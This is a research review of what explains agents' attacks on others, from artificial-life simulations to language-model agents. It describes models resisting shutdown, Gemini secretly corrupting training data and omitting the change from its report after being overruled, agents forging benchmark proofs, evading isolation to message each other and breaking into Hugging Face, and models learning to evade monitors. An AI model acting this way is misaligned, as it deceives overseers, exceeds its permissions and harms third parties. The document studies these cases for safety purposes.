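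*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes another measure, which compares how likely an agent's behaviour would be under two ways of generating behaviour, one more goal-directed than the other. It can provide evidence that the agent pursues a goal but, like the previous measure, can't distinguish between goals that would lead to the same actions.

### What it means to intend a harm

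Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define intention by asking what would make the act unnecessary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a rough idea: a person who does $a$ intends an outcome if they would not have done $a$ had it made no difference to that outcome. Their formal version compares $a$ with a set $R$ of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a set of outcomes $O$ if

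$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)]\ \le\ \max_{a'\in R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a'\ \text{with}\ O\ \text{fixed as}\ a\ \text{would leave it})\big]$$

and no smaller set has this property. Here $u$ is how much the agent values the result. In words, once the agent has those outcomes anyway, some alternative is at least as good as the act.

Suppose an agent values only energy. It can strike a neighbour, which uses 4 units and leaves a body worth 30, or leave the neighbour alone, which brings nothing. Striking therefore brings a net gain of 26 units. If the neighbour were certain to drop dead on the spot anyway, leaving it alone would bring 30 units and the agent would have no reason to strike, so by this definition it intended the death. If the agent was instead lunging for a plant and hit the neighbour on the way, a guaranteed death would not give it the plant. It would still lunge, so the death is a by-product.

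This comparison separates by-products from intended harm, but it puts the angler and the sadist in the same class, because both need the victim to suffer harm. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to guarantee the benefit and let the agent choose whether to do the harm. If the agent gets 30 units whatever it does, striking is worth 26 and leaving the neighbour alone is worth 30, so an agent that values only the units stops striking. An agent that also values the death itself at 10 units goes on striking, because striking is worth 36 to it. Only the second agent is hostile in the sense used here.

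An agent can also have two sufficient reasons for one attack. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb and gains equally from the deaths of Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Asking about one death at a time would imply, absurdly, that he intended neither, so the definition refers to sets of outcomes. The same problem arises when killing gives an agent food and also removes a competitor. If either benefit alone is enough to motivate the attack, the agent will still attack when one is taken away, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the missing benefit never mattered. The experiment has to remove the benefits together as well as separately.

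*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on and corrects this definition. Its example is a program that recommends videos and earns a point when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the point for certain. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible result, even though the program can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' version counts only outcomes that the agent believes it can influence, and only in circumstances where its action makes the difference.

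They also propose a version that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs or values. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which agents were trained to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though the coin had earned it the reward in training. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did respond to its position.

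The method can go wrong when the change to the situation carries extra information. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Both explanations are better than the naive reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Masumori and Ikegami's sentence about a simulation game has the same weakness, because it could change the model's role, its beliefs about the consequences, or both.

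Ward and colleagues' definition of intention excludes foreseen side effects, but some legal definitions count the near-certain side effects of a deliberate act as indirectly intended. A robot that tramples a neighbour every time it goes for food is unsafe even if the trampling is a by-product.

### Tests and their predictions

These definitions suggest a set of experiments for which the four explanations of an attack predict different results. The predictions in the table assume that the agent has had a chance to adjust to the change. Imitation applies only to language models.

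| Test | By-product | Means | Imitation | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every benefit of the harm | No change while the main behaviour still pays | Attacks fall | Little change if the story stays the same | Attacks continue |
| Supply the benefit without an attack | Attacks fall only if the main behaviour stops | Attacks fall | Little change if the story stays the same | Attacks continue |
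| Raise the cost of attacking | The harm disappears if the agent can separate it from the main behaviour | Attacks stop when the cost exceeds the gain | Depends on the character | Attacks continue after they stop paying |
| Describe the same rules in neutral words | No change | No change | Attacks fall or change form | No change |
| Move the agent to a setting where harm brings nothing | Harm only where a neighbour is in the way | Attacks are rare | Attacks occur where the setting resembles the story | The agent seeks out victims |
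| Inspect internals or written reasoning | The victim may not be represented at all | Attacks track the benefit | Attacks track the role or genre | Attacks track the victim's harm |

Experimenters who try to remove the benefit of an attack tend to think only of the obvious one. A dead neighbour may leave food, stop competing for plants, stop shooting back and, in a world with a maximum population, make room for a birth. Yaeger's experiment removed only the food.

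Supplying the benefit of an attack separately is often more informative than removing it, because the agent can then have the benefit without harming anyone. In Gathering, the experimenter could give an agent apples at a steady rate wherever its rival is. In a survival simulation, each agent could start with more energy than it can use. If the attacks continue, either the agent values the harm itself or the experimenter has missed another benefit.

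A hostile agent, like one that attacks for energy, will attack less as attacks take more energy, so the experimenter should check whether it stops at the break-even point. Suppose a kill yields 30 units of energy and the experimenter raises the energy needed for a kill in steps from 4 to 40. An agent that attacks only for energy should stop at about 30. One that continues at 35 may have another reason to attack, or it may have miscalculated. To help tell which, the experimenter should give the same agent a harmless way to get 30 units and raise the energy needed in the same steps.

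A change of wording needs a matching check that the model still understands the rules. Summerfield and colleagues suggest harmless cover stories for the same conflict. Instead of telling a model to finish a task and also to shut down, a researcher could tell it to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If it wavers in the same way over puddings, its wavering over shutdown is weak evidence of a wish to survive. For attacks, one could keep the arithmetic of the grid and rename the agents as warehouses and the kill as a stock transfer. (The model should still be able to explain what the command does to the other party.)

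Revenge needs a separate test, because an agent that hits back may be doing so to deter further attacks or because it wants the attacker to suffer. Researchers can check whether the agent still hits back when the attacker is about to leave for good and no third party is watching, since deterrence then has no further use. An agent that does is either hostile, copying a character who would be hostile, or following a habit that usually benefits it.

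Inspecting an agent's internals can rule out a motive more easily than it can establish one. The single-sensor controllers of Olson and colleagues' swarming prey have little capacity to represent a concept such as safety. Language models are harder to inspect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model moving through a two-dimensional grid towards a target. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and its moves mostly agreed with that map. When the model reasoned in writing, this activity shifted from spatial cues towards the choice of the next move. The same technique could show whether an attacking model's choices depend on the victim's energy, the attacker's own energy, or the victim itself.

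### A worked example

In an invented example, two language-model agents, A and B, each meet a neighbour in 100 separate trials and kill it in 40 of them. Every agent has its own food supply, so a death doesn't reduce competition.

| Condition | Kills by A | Kills by B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules and wording | 40 | 40 |
| Killing yields no energy, and the prompt makes this clear | 9 | 34 |
| The agent already has all the energy it can use | 7 | 33 |
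| Original rules in neutral words | 38 | 11 |
| Neutral words, and killing yields no energy | 6 | 8 |
| Command that does nothing, in the same place on the list | 5 (uses) | 6 (uses) |

Agent A kills for energy. Its kills fall from 40 to 9 when killing brings no energy and to 7 when the agent already has enough, while changing the prompt's wording hardly affects the number. Agent B kills nearly as often when killing brings no energy, but neutral wording removes most of its attacks, so the story suggested by the original prompt causes them.

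Under neutral wording, A kills six neighbours for no gain. These kills could easily be slips, because A also uses a command that does nothing five times in a hundred. With 100 trials, a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%, so a test of this size could miss a real but rare tendency to kill for no gain. It might be possible to detect such a tendency with thousands of trials.

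A hostile agent would instead make about 40 kills in each of the first five rows and use the empty command about five times. Before calling the agent hostile, a researcher would still want to know whether it seeks out victims and whether it prefers harming a neighbour to removing it painlessly. Real agents will often kill for more than one reason. If neutral wording halved the kills and removing the energy halved them again, the story and the energy would both be contributing to the killing.

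### Why a trait spreads and what an agent responds to

An experimenter can remove the payoff while the behaviour is evolving or afterwards. Yaeger evolved new populations in a world without carcasses, which shows whether selection favours the behaviour when it brings no meat. He could also have moved an adult cannibal from an old colony into such a world and recorded what it did. That would have shown what this particular network responds to.

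The answers can differ because an evolved network gets no feedback about the payoff from its behaviour. In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, networks have no memory and never change during life. If mutation links "neighbour ahead" to "attack", the agent will attack whenever it sees a neighbour, whether or not the neighbour's body holds anything. Polyworld's networks do change during life, but their Hebbian rule doesn't depend on whether an action led to a meal. Similarly, a well-fed cat stalks a piece of string because chasing small moving things fed its ancestors.

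The habit can outlast its usefulness in the population too. Suppose that attacking now brings nothing and costs a lineage 2% of its offspring in each generation, and that 1% of agents carry a mutation that stops it. The ratio of peaceful agents to attackers then grows by a factor of $1/0.98$ per generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the peaceful variant needs

$$t=\frac{\ln 99}{-\ln 0.98}\approx 227$$

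generations to reach half the population. Someone who watched for the first 50 generations after the payoff disappeared would see attacks continue almost unchanged and might take them for spite.

Reward-trained agents raise the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. The beam-use rates in Gathering show what training produced in each world, not how a trained agent responds when its world changes. If an agent trained in scarcity were moved to a field full of apples with its learning switched off, it might keep firing, as the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin. With learning switched on, it would probably stop after enough wasted shots. A language-model agent can respond within a single run because it reads a new description of the world at every step. But it responds to the description, which may be wrong. In the two-agent trial by Masumori and Ikegami, the prompt mentioned food that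 didn't exist.

The behavioural definition of intention has the same ambiguity. Ward and colleagues represent an agent as anything that maps a changed situation to a new way of behaving, and they acknowledge that this covers a very broad range of systems. A population under selection fits the description. If the experimenter removes the payoff and the descendants stop attacking, the population passes the test for intention, although every individual in it may have been as rigid as Braitenberg's vehicle. Anyone who attributes intention to evolved agents therefore has to specify whether they mean the individual or the process that shaped it.

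### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The best example of testing competing explanations comes from research on shutdown rather than attacks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a message warning that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

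A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, because shutdown would stop it from finishing the maths, or because it can't tell which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The original experiment is consistent with all three explanations. Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

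Palisade then changed the instructions. When the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can be hard to eliminate in some models and situations. This conclusion describes the models' behaviour and does not establish a motive.

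Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that unclear instructions were enough to explain the models' resistance to shutdown. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini with a prompt that said shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, by running the command again. The resistance disappeared, and it did not return when the models were also told they would be wiped and replaced by a newer system. Thorstad treats this addition as giving the models a reason for the request, but it is also a stricter test for a survival drive, which should produce more resistance when the stakes are higher.

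In the most useful control, the shutdown request came only after the model had finished its maths problems, and all three models complied every time. This suggests that any earlier resistance was aimed at finishing the task, because a model that valued its survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it.

The clarified prompt provides weaker evidence than the control. An instruction can stop an act by outweighing the motive, so compliance doesn't show that the model had no motive. A model that evades shutdown to finish its work might also use other means that nobody has thought to forbid. The clarified prompt changed both the priority and the explanation of how to comply, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had kept resisting after Palisade's clearer instructions.

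Thorstad adds that this is one study of one task in which resistance could do no serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a general problem. He concludes that the evidence falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. That is fair, although the control after the task bears only on the motive, not on the danger.

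The same two experiments would work for the migration runs. Anthropic could tell each Claude agent that leaving other people's accounts alone takes priority over finishing the job. It could also give every version of the backend its own permanent place on the server, so that each agent could finish its job, and still leave the rivals' accounts within reach. If the agents then left those accounts alone, their earlier sabotage was a means of finishing the job.

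### How far written reasoning reveals a motive

Unlike the other agents, language models can write down why they are about to do something, but earlier evidence gave reason for caution about relying on these explanations. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint to the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of those cases. (Another passage in the same paper gives this range as the share that left the hint out.) Such an omission isn't necessarily concealment, since the written steps may never have been a full record of what produced the answer.

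Lynch, Hughes and colleagues provide newer cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They use four kinds of evidence to judge why a model acted as it did: what it appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs or ablations. They treat the written reasoning cautiously.

In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a fictional AI project. It had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. In its reasoning, the model noted that the team would restart a cancelled job, and decided to "intervene subtly". It planned to put a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the real data, and then did so. The run appeared to succeed, and the model did not mention the change in its report.

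Reasoning like this is good evidence that the act was deliberate rather than an accident or a by-product, because the model named the file and its contents before creating it. The reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model wanted to stop the experiment, because the scenario had supplied the motive. The simulation gave Gemini a project message history in which it had already objected twice. Gemini may have shared the concern, or it may have continued playing the part of a colleague who had objected. Rerunning the simulation without the earlier objections would help to distinguish between these explanations.

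Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and it wrote in 12 of them that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged at similar rates whether it voiced this suspicion (7 of 12 runs) or not (4 of 8), which gives little sign that it was performing for an examiner. Lynch and colleagues point out that such small numbers are weak evidence either way, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Of the eleven other models, only one secretly sabotaged the experiment, in one of its 20 runs. These rates don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

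Reasoning that doesn't mention harmful intent is also hard to interpret. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a payment to himself, and never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a different run of the same scenario, it noticed that the figures would mislead the investors and refused to send them. The model could therefore recognise the problem, but we can't tell from its reasoning whether it did so in the run where it helped.

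An agent's later explanation of its actions is weaker evidence of intent than a plan it made beforehand. When the project lead questioned Gemini, it replied that it had put its own judgement above her instructions and had hidden what it did. Its earlier reasoning supports this confession, which might otherwise have been only a response to being accused. The apologies that Claude agents left after a truce lack such support, so they count for less.

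A direct test of whether an agent's written reasoning contributes to its attacks would be to edit that reasoning. Suppose an agent writes that it needs energy and then kills a neighbour. The researcher could delete the sentence about energy, or replace it with one stating that the agent has plenty, and let the model continue from the edited text many times. If the attacks become rarer, the written reason was helping to cause them, whereas an unchanged rate would mean that the model was going to attack anyway. Without such a test, the reasons that agents gave in the survival simulations and the migration experiment remain plausible but unconfirmed.

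### The cases compared

The table applies the same questions to the main cases. Tests marked "re-evolved" or "retrained" show why a behaviour arose in a population or in training, but not what a finished agent responds to. None of these studies tested whether an agent would still attack a victim within reach after being given everything it could gain from the attack, which is the test a claim of hostility would need most.

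| Case | What the designers built in | What made the attack pay | Tests | Explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyworld's cannibal colonies | A fighting output; bodies that turn into food | Meat at most in part; the colonies lived on nearby mates and free energy at birth | No carcasses; parents supply the child's energy (re-evolved) | Permanent colonies: artefact of the birth rule. Killing: means or by-product |
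| Tierra's hyper-parasites | Permission to run a neighbour's code | Captured processor time | None that removed the gain | Probably means; by-product still possible |
| Avida's predators | An attack instruction that mutation could add; a share of the victim's food | Food | Worlds with and without predators, which tested the effect on prey | Probably means |
| Large-scale ecology of Bejjani and colleagues | A lethal attack; edible remains | Food, fewer competitors, or both | Weaker attacks; shorter sight (re-evolved) | Means, with the main benefit unknown |
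| Gathering | A beam that removes a rival for a time, at no penalty | Time alone with the apples | Apple supply and length of removal (retrained) | Means |
| Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trial | A kill option, with its benefit stated in the prompt | The victim's energy | "Game" sentence | Means or imitation |
| Emergence World | Tools for punching, theft and arson; some roles that urge confrontation | Credits for theft, Influence for punching, nothing material for arson | Same roles with different models | Theft: probably means. Arson: imitation likely, revenge not excluded |
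| Claude agents in the migration experiment | Incompatible tasks; administrator rights; no channel for talking | A rival's program stays off the server | Different models; excerpts of reasoning | Means of finishing the task |

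## What the cases mean for AI safety

All of the attacks examined so far can be explained without hostility, but an agent that attacks as a means to something else can do just as much damage as a hostile one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they do not appear to have been hostile to the company.

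### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, working under reduced safeguards, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

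OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, which gave them access to private repositories and database records. ("Attack" has its computer-security meaning here, which covers the theft of access and information even if the victim can still act as before.)

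Many of these agents had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible, because no exploit of the specified flaw could work. Within hours the agents worked out how to forge the proof, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a proof obtained by cheating. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from files at Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models, which could give an agent several tags, tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications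 carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate, so it is uncertain which was more often the main one. None of the seven motives on their list is a wish to harm Hugging Face.

The agents' actions also suggest that they attacked Hugging Face as a means to an end, not to damage it. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines, and it held back on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. An agent out to damage the company would have had little reason to hold back. Another agent, which had organised much of the cheating, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the programs they had to exploit. This fits the same interpretation, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

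Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the forged proofs would have passed.

Early accounts treated the agents as innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation supports Carreira but contradicts the claim of ignorance. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they were doing something outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues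 found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human.

A safety test that looked only for malice or for a wish to deceive people would have missed all this. The agents put a great deal of work into falsifying their records, but they did it to fool a scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) writes, in a summary with the same title as the report, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

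The investigators could not establish how the agents had acquired this willingness to attack. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that same period for their work. Their remit did not cover training, where a lasting remedy would probably have to start.

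### Whether competition favours ruthless systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cooperating. Some even ended their own runs to get information for the others, giving up any chance of completing their own tasks. The best-known evolutionary argument about AI risk starts from competition instead. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from two premises that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

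Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Companies offer many different AI systems, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to weaken the safety measures that might otherwise determine which systems spread.

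Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend to be selfish. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and this causes an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Hendrycks's AI example is a system that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". It has more options than a system that never breaks the law, so it will sometimes do better, and companies will copy it.

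Hendrycks then considers whether evolution might produce kindness towards people. Reciprocity, he argues, would last only as long as people had something to offer in return. Selection can also favour helping relatives, when

$$rb > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ the cost to the helper and $r$ how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks's text reverses the inequality, but his conclusion needs only that $r$ between a person and an AI is close to zero.) Between two copies of one model, $r$ would be close to 1. Evolution could therefore produce AI systems that make sacrifices for each other and neglect us.

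The Hugging Face agents fit that description, but this doesn't show that selection made them that way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI suspects training models to work as subordinates of another agent played an important role in making them defer to one another. Such deference is an effect of reward, and changing the training could remove it without reversing generations of selection.

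The main objection to Hendrycks is that developers choose what to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if nobody chooses what gets copied. They acknowledge that breeding can also produce dangerous systems, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be a grave danger.

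An invented example shows where the two sides really differ. Suppose that a ruthless system gains 5% more users per product generation than a scrupulous one, and that developers detect and withdraw a fraction $q$ of the ruthless systems each time. The ratio of ruthless to scrupulous systems then changes by a factor of

$$1.05\,(1-q)$$

per generation. If developers catch 10% of the ruthless systems, the factor is 0.945 and ruthlessness dies out. But if one variety is harder to spot, so that they catch only 2% of it, the factor is 1.029 and that variety spreads. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 4.8%. Even a modest ability to recognise ruthlessness is enough to stop it here, but selection favours whatever developers can't see.

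Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so such hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is right about deliberate hiding, but in the example some variants have faults that the tests don't reveal, and nothing is hiding them deliberately.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

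In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reads their paper sympathetically but critically. He notes that Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem, though a safely confined one. They object to comparing AI systems with farm animals because farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI system escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. His comparison with chess programs is weak, because they can only choose chess moves, while the agents in OpenAI's test could run commands and reach other computers.

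Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody controls selection when anyone can copy and modify a published model. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their different tastes should pull the systems in different directions. That reply works for traits on which users disagree, but less well for a trait that nearly all of them want, such as finishing the job, if ruthlessness tends to come with it.

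Selection can also favour restraint, as it did in Echo's trading populations and after Bejjani and colleagues weakened their agents' attacks. But cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. A table of case studies in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) links selection pressures to collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, where customers pay more because sellers hold back from competing on price.

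The simulations show that selection can produce attacks when attacking gives an advantage. They can't establish Hendrycks's first premise, because their designers set the payoffs. Testing whether ruthless AI systems gain users would take market data on which systems companies adopt, keep and copy.

Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI models run competing businesses, provides slightly more relevant evidence. Anderson reports that Claude models in the test lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business-specific training and to training that made the models resist adversarial agents. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Hendrycks could point out that a developer produced ruthlessness while aiming at something else, and Boudry could point out that the developer noticed and removed it. Since the cause was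 training, the case doesn't show what selection among competing products would do.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Hostility that is an artefact of the rules or the reward calls for repairing them. Yaeger got rid of his permanent cannibal colonies by making parents supply their children's energy. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to remove the impossible tasks from the benchmark, since the agents that started the cheating usually had one. That would remove what prompted the attack, but the agents would be just as willing to attack when they get stuck, and people will sometimes give them impossible tasks by mistake.

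If agents attack as a means to something else, the remedy is to reduce the benefit of attacking or to offer a harmless way to get the same benefit. Researchers have tried penalties and altered rewards in Gathering's successors, with mixed results. Telling the Hugging Face agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the break-in, because they would have had no need to look for the answer elsewhere. But they would also have learned that their forged proofs would pass, and OpenAI would have rewarded cheating instead. It might be better to reward agents for showing that a task is impossible, provided that somebody checks the claim. Otherwise agents would gain by declaring difficult tasks impossible.

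Where apparent hostility is imitation, developers need to change prompts and training. Boudry thinks that apparent deception and blackmail by language models come largely from their skill at continuing a story. If so, rewriting a prompt that reads like a thriller should reduce such behaviour. But developers can't rewrite everything an agent will read in use, such as messages from other agents. Anderson warns that one feature of a shared environment could affect many copies of a model at once. Training therefore has to make models behave well across different stories, and only tests with varied wording can show whether it has succeeded.

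Restricting access helps whatever the cause, but it covers only the routes that somebody has thought to close. Ray's write protection in Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other regardless of how they had evolved, but it left a gap that parasites used. OpenAI isolated its agents, but they communicated through a shared service that they needed for their work.

Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, add that imperfect containment of an evolving system selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This applies only if the systems that escape reproduce. Training can have a similar effect without reproduction. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour earns a high reward and a monitor penalises it, models may learn to do it more subtly. Keeping the monitor's output out of training avoids that direct pressure, but developers may reintroduce some of it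 if they keep rebuilding a model until the monitor stops flagging it.

### Two kinds of mistake

Calling an artefact hostile leads people to the wrong remedy. If Yaeger had assumed his cannibals were vicious and removed their ability to fight, the colonies would probably have survived, because they did not depend on fighting. Such descriptions also alarm the public needlessly, as the reports about Gathering did when they described temporary removal from a game as killing. Readers who later learn that nothing died may take the next report less seriously, even if its evidence is better.

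The opposite mistake is to dismiss an attack as "only an artefact" and carry on. In the Hugging Face case, the tasks were broken, the models had reduced safeguards, and Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for these evaluations. OpenAI's technical report states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. All of this may be true, but detecting an attack doesn't make an agent less willing to attack.

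There were also earlier signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Anderson adds that OpenAI had cleared the agents' original message board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again. People may simply have overlooked these signs rather than explained them away, but the result was the same.

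Missing a dangerous system can be worse than raising a false alarm. People can usually correct a false alarm, though this takes work and loses them some credibility, whereas some of the harm from a dangerous system is permanent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. People can take that seriously without calling the agents hostile, since a frightening label doesn't make a precaution more effective. Weak evidence may justify a precaution that requires few resources.

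### A decision with the motive unknown

Suppose a delivery company is about to release an agent that schedules its vans. In 12 of 400 test runs, the agent cancelled another agent's jobs. The company then finds that a fault in the test made the two agents share a limit on bookings, which wouldn't happen in use. This fault may have caused the cancellations, but they may also have a cause that will persist, such as a readiness to remove competitors whenever vans are short, or a habit learned from stories about ruthless managers.

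The company can repair the test and release the agent unchanged, release it without permission to cancel other agents' jobs, or delay the release until ablations reveal the cause. The table gives an invented cost for each outcome. If the cause persists, even a restricted agent does some harm in other ways, and a delayed agent is released with the restriction.

| Option | Cost if the fault was the only cause | Cost if the cause persists |
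|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 1,000 |
| Remove the permission and release | 20 | 120 |
| Delay, find the cause, then decide | 60 | 180 |

If $p$ is the probability that the cause persists, the expected costs are $1000p$ for releasing the agent unchanged, $20+100p$ for removing the permission, and $60+120p$ for waiting. Releasing it unchanged is cheapest only if $p$ is below about 2.2%, so the company would have to be almost 98% sure that it was looking at an artefact. Otherwise it should remove the permission, which it can decide without knowing the motive. It can study the cause after the release.

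The answer changes if the agent can't do its job without the permission. Suppose removing it causes a loss of 400 instead of 20. The expected losses are then $1000p$, $400+100p$ and $60+500p$, and waiting has the lowest expected loss whenever $p$ is between 12% and 85%. Knowing the cause is most valuable when the general precaution itself causes a large loss.

The harm that remains after the restriction also depends on the agent's motive. An agent that cancelled jobs out of a habit of phrasing might stop once the command was gone. One that wanted the vans might look for another way to get them, and a hostile agent might look for another way to hurt its neighbour. Further tests should therefore start by checking the figure of 100 for remaining harm.

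OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists measures that cover several causes at once: tighter network access, monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training, and better incident response. That is sensible while the cause is uncertain, but if the behaviour stops, it will be hard to tell which measure stopped it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced a behaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address that cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

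### What evaluators recommend and what they have tested

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They list seven factors that contribute to these failures, including selection pressures, unequal information and problems of trust. Before the Hugging Face attack, they warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has.

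Developers would therefore have to test agents in groups as well as alone, and Anderson finds that they hardly do. The only group tests he finds in developers' published safety reports are Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability in the report accompanying Anthropic's Opus 5. Testing a single agent might reveal that it is willing to cheat, but it can't show how cheating spreads once hundreds of agents can read each other's messages.

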